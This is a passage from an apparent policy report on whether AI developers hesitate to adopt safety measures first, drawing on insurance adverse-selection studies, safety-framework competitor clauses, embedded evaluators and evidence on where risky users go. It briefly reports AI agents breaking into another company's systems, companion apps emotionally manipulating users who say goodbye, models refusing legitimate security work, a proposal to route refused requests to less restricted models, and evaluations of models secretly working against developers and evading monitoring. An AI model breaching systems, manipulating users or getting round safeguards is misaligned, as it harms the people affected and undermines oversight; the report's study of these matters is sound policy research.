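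Peterson used a model of people's choices to simulate the effects of other policies. In the model, the share of people in high-coverage plans fell from 22% before the new drugs to 6% afterwards. If the government had paid only 20% of costs above the threshold and insurers the rest, the share would have fallen to 1.6%, and high coverage would have cost nearly $235 a month more than low coverage. With perfect risk adjustment, about 36% of people would have chosen high coverage, at an extra $25 a month. No real formula could adjust perfectly, so this last result shows only how much of the problem came from selection.

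Limited enrolment periods make it harder for people to wait until they are ill before choosing a better plan. In Medicare's drug programme, people choose their plan for the following year between October and December. There is little evidence on the effect of such limits alone. The study of Medicare Advantage attributes an earlier reduction in advantageous selection to a revised risk adjustment formula combined with restrictions on members' freedom to leave each month, but it does not separate their effects. The reduction later reversed.

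People are often slow to switch even when the rules allow it. Polyakova (2016), in *Regulation of Insurance with Adverse Selection and Switching Costs*, found that this inertia helped sustain a Medicare drug market in which people had sorted themselves by risk. But Polyakova estimates that members would have gained an average of $400 to $600 a year, or 20% to 30% of annual spending, if they had actively chosen their plans. Discouraging users from switching chatbots might protect a first adopter from new arrivals, but it would also keep people with companies that served them badly.

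Geruso, Layton and colleagues (2023), in *The Two-Margin Problem in Insurance Markets*, point out that people choose both whether to buy insurance and which plan to buy, and that adverse selection can affect both choices. Sick people may be more likely to buy insurance and, if they do, to choose a generous plan. A policy that reduces one problem often makes the other worse.

If a government penalizes people who have no insurance, the people who enter the market are mostly healthy and tend to choose cheap plans. With healthier members, these plans can lower their prices further, which draws more people away from generous plans. The generous plans are left with sicker members and have to charge more. Risk adjustment has the opposite effect. It moves money from cheap plans to generous ones, but the cheap plans then have to raise their prices, and some healthy people stop buying insurance.

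Geruso and colleagues simulated these effects using data on prices, choices and costs from a subsidized insurance market in Massachusetts. A penalty large enough to get everyone insured raised enrolment by about 25 percentage points, but it could reduce the generous plans' market share by more than 15 points, about a third of their original share. Risk adjustment strong enough to leave only generous plans could reduce the share of people with insurance by as much as 15 points.

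A government that looked at only one of these choices could therefore do harm while appearing to succeed. Geruso and colleagues find that the best strength for one policy depends on the strength of the other. A weak penalty for going uninsured can be best when risk adjustment is weak, and a strong penalty can be best when risk adjustment is strong.

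## What AI developers have adopted, when, and on what conditions

Nobody has published data on AI users comparable to insurers' claims records, but developers do announce safety measures, often with conditions. The announcement dates show which developer went first and how long the others took, but not why they waited. Most of the announcements concern internal measures, which do not directly sort users.

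### Who went first and who followed

Frontier safety frameworks have the clearest adoption record. They set out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and which safeguards it then requires. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, counted thirteen organizations with frameworks by October 2025. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a few months later, Williams and Freund put the total at twelve companies. The counts may differ only because Shanghai AI Lab, one of the thirteen, is a research institute, in which case no new company had adopted a framework in between. California, New York and the EU have since begun to require frameworks by law, so a new one is no longer good evidence of a voluntary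 choice.

| Measure | First adopter | Known followers | Time taken to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety framework | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, by end of 2023; Google DeepMind, May 2024; Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, February 2025 | Under 4 months; 8 months; 17 months |
| Stronger safeguards against biological misuse | Anthropic, May 2025 | Unnamed companies, by February 2026 | At most 9 months |
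| Outside testing before release | OpenAI, March 2023 (order uncertain) | Anthropic, by November 2024 | At most 20 months |
| Outside assessment of internal models and practices | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, early 2026 | – | None |
| Outside review of a company's own risk report | Anthropic, 2025 | None found by November 2026 | – |
| Evaluators with employee-like access | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026, with narrower access | 1 month |

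Anthropic (2026) claims that its framework prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones "within a few months". This is accurate for OpenAI but understates the delay for Google DeepMind, which took eight months. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all published frameworks in February 2025, the same month Google DeepMind revised its own. This timing suggests that the companies were responding to a common deadline or event as well as to each other.

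The safeguards against biological misuse are mainly classifiers, automated filters that check what users type and what the model writes and block dangerous content. Anthropic switched them on for its new model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before it had established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. Anthropic reports that some other companies now have similar filters, but does not say which companies or when they adopted them.

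Precise dates would still be hard to interpret. A company needs these filters only once its models could help someone make a biological weapon, so a late adopter may simply have had weaker models.

This is also the only clearly exclusionary measure in the table, and the harm it prevents would fall almost entirely on outsiders. In the earlier example of identity checks, a developer whose risky users harm only outsiders saves nothing by removing them, so it has no financial reason to go first. Anthropic went first anyway, at what it calls a reasonable cost, and says its own framework pushed it to build the filters. A public promise can therefore lead a company to act before its rivals, even where the simple model predicts it would wait.

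It is unclear which company first had outsiders test its models. OpenAI dates its support for independent tests of early model versions to the launch of GPT-4, but several companies, including Anthropic, ran informal trials in those years. By 2025 the practice was more substantial. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed the American and British government AI safety institutes and three independent organizations as testers of its o3 model, and said that they had received both early versions and final release candidates.

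In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI went further and simultaneously let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They gave METR access to the unedited reasoning that the models produce before they answer, and shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, then a public one after the companies had approved what it could disclose. Because all four took part, none had to accept this scrutiny alone. However, they were risking embarrassment and the exposure of trade secrets rather than an influx of costly users.

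Anthropic has submitted risk reports to outside review, and no rival appears to have done the same. When METR reviewed a pilot report in 2025, Anthropic supplied internal documents, answered written questions and made key employees available for interviews. METR reviewed two more of Anthropic's reports in 2026, one on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and one on AI that automates AI research. Anthropic did more here than it had promised, because its policy did not yet require outside review of its current models.

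### Promises that depend on rivals

A framework is a burden partly because it binds a developer in advance, so a rival without one can release a model while the developer is still building safeguards. At least six of the thirteen organizations refer in their frameworks, explicitly or implicitly, to what rivals do. Such a passage is a competitor clause if it lets the developer adjust its safeguards according to its rivals' behaviour.

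These clauses rely on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to some baseline. The baseline might be a world without AI or the company's previous model, but under a competitor clause it is whatever rivals already offer. Williams and colleagues think marginal risk is generally a sensible measure but find this baseline odd. They doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to let it cut safety because a competitor had killed more passengers.

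In 2023 Anthropic's clause let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer were about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it, and only after consulting the government. Anthropic broadened the clause in October 2024. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that it would then be adding little to the total risk. It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

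In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause with more conditions. The clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that a rival has developed or released a highly capable system without comparable ones, and if lowering them does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to prove it. It is unclear whether the clause remains in the revised framework that OpenAI announced in August 2026.

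Google DeepMind went furthest in making its own adoption conditional. In February 2025 it wrote that whether it adopted its protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. It deleted this sentence in September 2025, but the revised text still allows weaker protection for a model's weights when public models with similar abilities have weaker security. Google DeepMind also still says that some safeguards do much less good unless the whole industry adopts them.

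Under the other three companies' definitions, rivals' models can affect whether a company's own model counts as dangerous. Meta counts a model as critically dangerous only if a catastrophe would not happen without "this particular model". Read literally, a rival's equally dangerous model could keep Meta's from ever reaching the threshold, so Meta would have no safeguards in place to lower. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta uses this test in practice. Microsoft considers what a model adds to currently available tools, including models that anyone can download. Amazon similarly compares a model with existing research and tools, which may or may not include rivals' models.

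Anthropic and OpenAI justify these clauses by arguing that once a rival offers a dangerous capability without safeguards, their own safeguards do less to make the world safer. For misuse, that holds only if the people they turn away go to the rival. This connects their argument to adverse selection, because it assumes the same movement of risky users that an exclusionary measure may cause. But the developers treat that movement as a reason why safeguards may be futile, not as something that affects their own costs. Williams and colleagues question whether misusers would switch so readily.

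### GovAI's objections

Before lowering its safeguards, a company would have to establish that a rival's model was as dangerous as its own, that the rival's safeguards were weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards too would add little risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably, and none of the frameworks explains how they would do it.

Companies struggle to judge even their own models, as Anthropic's uncertainty about Claude Opus 4 shows. To judge a rival's model, they may have to rely on public documents that use different tests or exaggerate what the model can do. Safeguards are even harder to assess, because companies keep some of them secret and outsiders cannot always infer them from how a model behaves. Misjudging a rival's model or its safeguards could lead a company to weaken its own safeguards when it should not, and commercial pressure makes such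 mistakes more tempting.

Whether total risk would stay the same also depends on the kind of harm. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice or helps someone attempt suicide, the number of victims depends on how many people use chatbots with similarly weak protections. A company that weakened its protections because a rival's were weak would expose its own users to these harms too, so marginal risk is a poor reason to delay crisis support.

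The risk of losing control of an AI system accumulates in a similar way. Williams and colleagues point out that if one model has a 1% chance of causing a loss of control, two such models could double the risk. If each of the thirteen organizations with frameworks accepted an independent 1% risk because it seemed small, the chance of at least one loss of control would be about 12%.

This is one way standards could slip without anyone making an obviously reckless decision. The decline could also be sudden. If each company measures itself against its competitors, the least responsible one sets the baseline, and one company that lowers its standards can lead many others to do the same.

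Taken literally, OpenAI's conditions deal with the problem of hidden safeguards, because a company that cannot confirm a rival's weakness is not allowed to use the clause. But OpenAI judges the evidence itself, so it might still accept weak evidence. Its promise to stay more protective than the rival is less reassuring. Suppose every company's safeguards score 9 out of 10 and one company drops to 3. OpenAI could then drop to just above 3, and so could any other company with the same clause. If that first company later fell to 1, they could all follow it down again.

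Williams and colleagues describe no case in which a company has used its clause, so the harm from using one remains hypothetical. But even an unused clause can make developers less willing to adopt a costly safeguard first, because they cannot be sure that their rivals will keep theirs.

The law may discourage companies from weakening safeguards. Williams and colleagues note that a company that recognizes a risk, adopts a safeguard and later weakens it will find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. It also can't count on being excused because other companies were equally careless. In their analogy, a man works in five asbestos mines, and exposure in any two would have been enough to cause his cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that he would have fallen ill without exposure in that mine, yet some courts would hold all the owners liable. GovAI presents this as a possible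 risk, not as a full legal analysis.

The same reasoning might delay adoption. If withdrawing a safeguard leaves a company more exposed than never having introduced it, a company unsure about crisis support has a reason not to try it. This is an inference from GovAI's argument, and the risk of liability for never acting on a known danger could outweigh that reason.

### How Anthropic changed its position

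Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions implied that it would stop developing and releasing models if it could not keep the risks acceptable, but version 3.0 has no such promise. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic's unconditional commitments include keeping its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons and publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes a list of nonbinding safety goals. It has moved some stronger measures into its recommendations for the industry, notably security that can stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights. When a decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must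 approve the risk report.

Anthropic gives several reasons. It had hoped that when a model reached a dangerous capability, there would be clear evidence with which to persuade governments and rivals. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but passing did not prove that they could help someone make a weapon, and slower laboratory trials finished only after more powerful models had appeared. Governments had also moved slowly, and no single company could put in place alone some of the safeguards that Anthropic expected to need later. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND that describes the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

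Anthropic also argues in the policy that if it slowed down while others did not, less responsible developers would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The old rules also gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but largely accept this reasoning. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it will not honour. They also welcome the risk reports, especially because these can cover models that Anthropic uses internally but has not released.

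Their objections are nonetheless serious. A pause would have been a convincing signal that Anthropic thought the danger was real. Calling the risk unacceptable in a report and then defending the decision to go ahead will not have the same effect. Rivals may treat the change as permission to weaken their own promises without adding any transparency. Anthropic also still largely evaluates its own work. And if the real obstacle is collective action, they argue, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

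Trust has suffered as well. The old policy always had an escape clause in a footnote, but many people took the promise to pause as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. Others say the promise was stronger than Anthropic now suggests.

Under its old policy, Anthropic would start with strong safeguards and lower them only if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Under the new policy, it will start with weaker safeguards and strengthen them only if others do or if it has a clear lead. If every developer followed the old policy, all would start with strong safeguards and have no grounds to weaken them. If they all followed the new one, they would start with weaker safeguards and wait for one another, unless one had a clear lead. These two outcomes resemble those in the version of the crisis-support example where "all adopt" and "none adopts" are both stable.

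Defenders of the change could reply that the comparison is unrealistic because rivals were never going to follow the old rule. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If they were right, version 3.0 mostly made an existing reluctance public.

Version 3.0 also promises that Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and can match them at comparable cost. This promise could shorten the wait, because rivals that trust it have less to fear from going first. In the crisis-support example, a developer would adopt if it could count on a prompt match. But Anthropic has promised only to make an effort, and it can't match safeguards that it can't observe.

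### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Two pledges made in September 2026 allow a more direct comparison of a leader and a follower. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to do the same on 12 September. Unlike outsiders who only test the finished model, embedded evaluators can watch a model during training, talk to staff and check whether a company keeps its safety commitments.

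In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on 18 September, Anthropic said that Accenture, a consulting company, would supply evaluators through its AI business, Faculty. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, but many details were still unsettled. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying for the evaluation while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better.

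On the same day, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organizations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, to do no other significant business with the companies, and to accept no payment that depends on their findings. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published three days later, recommended continuous assessment, detailed reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns.

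Citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. They feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. Ideas included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic replied that this account did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting the right to approve whole reports.

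Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, about a month after the pledge. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction.

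Anthropic does not give every outside evaluator these terms. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* appeared on 16 November, nine weeks after Altman's pledge and one month after Anthropic's agreement with METR. It names four assessors:

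| Assessor at OpenAI | Task | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; talks mainly to approved staff |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; approved models, documents and researchers only |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the quality of its monitoring | Narrower than METR had proposed |
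| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

OpenAI lets METR set its own priorities within a reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe fixed periods of work, so neither pilot provides the continuous assessment that GovAI recommended.

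Critics said these terms fell short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answers that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to additional staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has too much say over what the assessors may investigate.

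Mowshowitz (2026) gives a more balanced assessment in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomes the choice of assessors and considers their investigations valuable, but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's work looks much like a contract to help OpenAI. The publication terms do offer some protection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees have told it only with formal confirmation from OpenAI or independent proof, but it can report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something.

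Judged by date alone, OpenAI followed faster here than in any other case in the table, but it adopted a weaker version of the measure. If the public cannot tell deep access from shallow, a follower can get much of the credit while doing less, as sellers of poor cars do in Akerlof's market. Outsiders could partly tell the difference here because Apollo and Transluce published their terms and critics examined them within days. Telling the difference would be harder for measures whose terms stay private.

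It is also uncertain how much Anthropic's example influenced OpenAI. OpenAI linked the programme to a voluntary agreement that AI companies had signed at the White House, and did not mention Altman's pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concludes that political pressure forced OpenAI to act. OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in the summer, and California had just sued OpenAI over that and other incidents. But Mowshowitz writes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything. Informed observers disagree even about a decision this public, so the dates in the table can hardly show why Google DeepMind took eight months to publish a framework. It might have been waiting for its rivals, learning from them, or just drafting the document.

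### The reasons that developers give

In the frameworks and announcements described here, developers say they hold back because some safeguards are too hard for one company and others do little good unless rivals adopt them too. They also say that a company that slows down alone may fall behind, and that outside evaluators may leak a company's secrets. No developer mentions a fear of attracting costlier or riskier users, or a hope of sending them to a competitor.

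That silence is weak evidence, because a company can have a motive well before it admits to it. Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that no framework explicitly mentioned competitive disadvantage as a reason for lowering safeguards, although they suspected that companies had it in mind. Four months later, Anthropic cited the danger of falling behind as a main reason for rewriting its policy. A company would be even less willing to admit that it hoped suicidal users would go elsewhere.

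The frameworks are also unlikely to contain such an admission, because they deal with catastrophes such as biological attacks, not the cost of helping people in distress. The dates when companies adopted protective measures such as staffed crisis support would be more informative. The companies' internal documents from before each decision would be better evidence than those dates of why they waited.

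## Evidence on where risky AI users go

A developer has reason to worry about attracting risky users, or to hope that a rival will get them, only if such users switch products in noticeable numbers. There is little public evidence on whether they do. OpenAI has estimated how many of its users are in distress, and journalists have followed some of the teenagers whom another company turned away. But there appears to be no published count of users switching chatbots after a company adopts a safety measure, and a company that had one might prefer to keep it private.

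### People in distress

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users talk about suicide, about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, the first and third groups would each have about 1.2 million people and the second about 560,000, though some people belong to more than one group.

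These figures show how many people a rival's crisis support might attract, but not whether it would attract any. To find out, OpenAI would have to compare the shares before and after a rival introduced such support. But it warns that its future figures may not be comparable with these, because its methods and its users' behaviour will change.

Detection errors could also hide a lot of movement between chatbots. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to avoid missing too many real cases. Suppose that 1,500 of a chatbot's million users are in crisis, and that its detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. It flags about 2,350 people, of whom roughly 1,000 are false alarms. If a tenth of the users in crisis then left for a rival, the number flagged would fall by only 135. A rise in the false alarm rate to one in 880 would offset that drop.

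OpenAI published the estimates alongside a protective update to GPT-5, the model that runs ChatGPT. The results it reported for the update cover the quality of answers and not who uses ChatGPT. It estimates that answers in these sensitive conversations now fall short of its standards 65% to 80% less often. Clinicians who compared answers in difficult cases found 39% to 52% fewer bad answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o, an older model, although they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

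This kind of measure should cause less adverse selection than staffed crisis support. Once a developer has trained a model to answer better, each additional distressed user costs it little beyond the legal risk. The same update could attract people who are thinking about suicide and drive away some who have grown too attached to the chatbot. OpenAI now trains ChatGPT to encourage emotionally reliant users to spend time with other people, and someone who wants an AI partner may prefer an app that acts like one.

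Attachment could also keep users on their current app. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that a classifier had judged relevant to teenagers. They found that a companion's memory of earlier conversations helps users become attached to it, and that users can feel guilt or grief over it even though they know it is artificial. This supports the idea that the people who most need protection may be the least likely to switch. But people who post on Reddit about their AI companions are probably more attached than most users, and the study did not count how many switched apps.

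### Minors whom Character.AI turned away

The best-documented case is Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI characters, most of them invented by other users. In October 2025 the company announced that it would stop people under 18 from having open-ended chats. The announcement followed several lawsuits accusing the company of endangering children, according to *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025). It limited minors to two hours a day at first and began the full ban in late November. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the company called its approach more conservative than its peers' and that it would lose about 10% of its 20 million users because of the ban.

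This was an exclusionary measure, so some minors should have gone to rivals, and some seem to have done so. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) describes Reddit threads full of teenagers pleading for alternatives, and small developers who went there to recruit them. Dennis Colley, who launched an app called HereHaven in January 2026, said people were leaving Character.AI and he was "totally trying to capitalise on it". He said his core users were roughly 16 to 25 years old. Minh Luong said users from Character.AI communities came to his platform, OpenCharacter, "almost immediately", and that it now has 100,000 users. A third app, Seewa AI, had attracted fewer than 400 users.

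These figures come from the developers themselves, and the Bureau does not say how much of OpenCharacter's growth came after the ban. Even if all 100,000 of its users had been minors from Character.AI, they would be only 5% of the roughly 2 million minors the ban covered.

These rivals wanted the users whom Character.AI had excluded, which is more informative than their size. Seewa AI sells subscriptions at $12.49 and $24.99 a month. Many of the platforms that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reviewed require at most a ticked box as proof of age. Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs a role-play app called AICHIKI, said that stronger age checks would only drive users away, though he had raised his own minimum age from 13 to 16. The rivals' behavior resembles the version of the identity-check example in which the rival does not follow because risky users cost it nothing. A one-person company may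 also worry less about lawsuits because it has little to lose.

Minors who moved may find it hard to leave again. The Bureau cites research by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School on 1,200 goodbyes in the six most downloaded companion apps. The apps responded to 37.4% of the goodbyes with emotional manipulation, such as an appeal to guilt. A follow-up study found that these tactics could increase engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Character.AI was one of the six apps, so these tactics may previously have helped it keep users from switching to rivals.

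Other minors may never have left Character.AI. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on the platform, notes that the company enforces its age limits weakly and that minors reportedly still get in.

Character.AI's owner filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and its court papers offer uncertain support for this. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) reports about 12 million monthly users, including at least 2 million children. If that is right, the number of minors had not fallen in the year since the announcement, and their share of users had risen from 10% to 17%. But UNIAN's *Збанкрутілий ШІ-стартап виставив на торги особисті чати 21 млн користувачів*, a Ukrainian report that relays one by the technology site Gizmodo, gives more than 2 million minors among over 21 million people whose chats the company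 has stored. Minors are again about 10% of that total, which suggests that the 2 million may include old accounts that minors no longer use.

The total number of users appears to have fallen by 8 million, four times the loss the ban was forecast to cause, but adults had their own reasons to leave. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* reports a revolt over advertisements, usage limits, frustrating guardrails and a smaller choice of models.

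The bankruptcy also does not show that excluding minors was a commercial mistake. Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*, and its chief executive also blamed legal costs and investors' fear of litigation. Several lawsuits began before the ban. A company that removes risky users still has to pay for harm it has already done them, so exclusion saves money more slowly than in the simple example.

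Age is also a crude guide to risk. Business Standard's *How do teens use AI companions?*, by the researchers who studied Character.AI, cites a Pew survey in which 12% of American teenagers had used AI for emotional support or advice, while 54% had used it for homework. A ban on all minors therefore probably turns away many who would have cost the company no more than a typical user.

### Malicious users

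Less is known about which models people use when they intend harm, because they have good reason to hide it. The competitor clauses in developers' safety frameworks rest on the assumption that these people can easily find a less protected model. Williams and colleagues at GovAI give three conditions that must hold for a company to lower its safeguards to a rival's level without increasing the risk of misuse.

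| Condition | GovAI's verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious users know about the rival's riskier model | Questionable | Its dangerous abilities may not be public knowledge |
| They can switch to it with little trouble | Questionable | Switching is probably cheap in most cases, but some models are harder to use, especially open ones |
| Using both models gives them no extra help | Unlikely | The models may have different strengths |

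These verdicts are judgements rather than measurements, and the policy brief did not go through formal peer review. The first two conditions matter for adverse selection. If malicious users don't know which model has the weakest safeguards, many will choose the best-known one. A famous developer could then have more malicious users than a careless but obscure competitor, and some of those users might give up altogether after a refusal.

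The third condition matters because people who benefit from combining models may already use several. In the identity-check example, the rival adopts checks too because the first adopter's 50 risky users move to it. If those 50 people had already been using both chatbots, the rival would gain no new risky users. Checks would then cost it $1,425 and save only $1,250, so it would have no financial reason to adopt them.

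Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, claims that state-sponsored groups banned by leading AI developers "simply moved" to models that they run themselves, but it cites no source. If this is true, the bans did not burden rival developers with these users. The banned groups resemble rejected borrowers who leave the lending market, except that they can still do harm.

A developer cannot confirm from its own records that a banned user has moved to a competitor, because the user may instead have opened another account or given up.

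### Security professionals whom safeguards refuse

Some legitimate work looks much like an attack. A defender may need a model to explain how a piece of malware works, and a criminal might ask for the same explanation. Cisco Talos complains that stricter safeguards impose a "safety penalty" on defenders, who have to do the work by hand when a model refuses.

Its main example is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. The commercial model that Hugging Face normally used refused to help investigate. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open model with fewer restrictions, and the change delayed its response. Hugging Face is unusual because its business is hosting open models. Cisco Talos says most organizations could not have switched so quickly.

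Cisco sells security products and has an interest in how companies spend their security budgets. Its post gives no figures for how often models refuse defenders or how many defenders have switched providers. Cisco suggests that more might switch now because the leading commercial models used to be good enough to make up for their refusals, but open models have since closed most of the gap in reasoning. It also points to companies that will run an open model for customers, which would reduce the switching costs that GovAI expected to be high.

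One of its proposals is for a security team to keep its usual model and automatically send only the refused requests to a less restricted one. The developer would keep the customer but lose the sensitive work, so a count of cancelled subscriptions would not reflect that loss.

Losing even a few ordinary users can make an exclusionary measure much more expensive. In the identity-check example, the first adopter loses $175 if every ordinary user stays. If each user is worth $20 a year, as in the crisis-support example, losing ten of the 950 would roughly double that loss. Professional customers may be worth far more than average.

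A developer can try to keep these customers through vetted access, in which it checks who they are and what they do, then lifts some restrictions for those it approves. This directly addresses hidden risk, because the developer can distinguish a hospital's security team from an anonymous user. But approval takes time and may favour large organizations with the documents to prove what they do. If a company has not applied before an attack, the model could still refuse to help it during one. To judge such a programme, a developer could compare how many approved and unapproved security customers leave after it tightens its safeguards, while allowing for the possibility that those who apply are already more loyal.

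### Ordinary users and a reputation for safety

Safer developers can take on some additional risky customers if they also attract enough ordinary ones. Williams and colleagues suggest that a company known for safety may earn a "trust premium" that helps it win customers, partners and skilled staff, but they do not estimate the size of this premium.

An apparent example came in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Anthropic's model Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's download chart within days, and cites this as a sign that putting competition before safety may not win over consumers.

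Publicity could also explain the downloads, since the dispute was major news. Some people may have downloaded Claude to protest against the government or against OpenAI, which announced its own deal with the department hours later. Anthropic had also just dropped the implied promise to pause from its safety policy, so the downloads came after it had weakened one safety commitment and taken a public stand on another. Few new users would have compared the two. A chart position also doesn't show how many people kept using the app, or whether they cost more or less than average to serve.

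The download chart is weak evidence about crisis support in particular. When a developer publicly refuses to supply AI to a government for certain uses, even people who have never used a chatbot can admire the decision, but crisis support gets less attention unless it fails.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department is better evidence of where a customer goes when a developer refuses it. The department wanted uses that Anthropic would not allow, and it had an agreement with OpenAI within hours. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics say its agreement leaves broad room for military use. Like the small companion apps, OpenAI accepted a customer its rival had turned away. However, a banned fraudster can't attract a competitor's interest the way a government department with a large budget can.

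### Data that would measure the sorting

Researchers could study whether risky users switch products by following the same people across several AI products before and after one developer adopts a safety measure. They would need to classify each person's risk before the change, because a new product may affect behaviour. They would also need to follow users of products whose safeguards stayed the same, to separate the effect of the measure from general trends.

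Some of this information already exists, but in separate places. Market research firms can see which apps people have. EMARKETER's *Inside the genAI traffic pattern that's causing ChatGPT to lose out*, for instance, cites Sensor Tower data showing that 6.4% of people with the ChatGPT app also have Claude. But these firms cannot tell which of those people are in crisis. Developers can estimate who is in crisis from conversations, but do not see what their users do elsewhere. An independent body could link the two kinds of record with users' consent, although people with something to hide would be the least likely to agree.

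Visit counts alone are too crude to show where risky users go. An analysis of 110 companion sites, cited by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, puts UK visits at between 46 million and 91 million a month. That range is so wide that the count could be off by the equivalent of 1.5 million people visiting once a day.

Even a large panel would contain few people in distress. If 0.15% of users talk about suicide in a given week, a random panel of 100,000 would include about 150 of them. If 1% of those switched to a chatbot with better crisis support, researchers would expect to see one or two switch. They would need a panel of nearly 7 million to observe 100 such moves.

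Starting with the people who arrive would be easier. A developer that introduced crisis support could ask new users which chatbot they had used before, then compare how often new and existing users needed help, much as Peterson did with the costs of Medicare members. It would also need the same figures for new users from before the launch, since new users may differ from long-term users even without crisis support. If the share in crisis rose only among people coming from rivals without such support, that would be good evidence of adverse selection.

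Minors would be easier to study because there are more of them. They reportedly made up 10% of Character.AI's users, so a panel of 20,000 users would have included about 2,000 minors. With parental consent, researchers could have recorded which apps these teenagers opened in the months before and after the ban, and how many stopped using companion apps.

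## How AI development differs from other markets with adverse selection

Health insurers, employers and lenders lose money on the customers or workers they would rather avoid. AI developers often don't lose money on such customers, and their market differs in other ways that change the cost of adopting safety measures before competitors do. The last column of the table is an inference from the theory and evidence already described, not a finding about AI.

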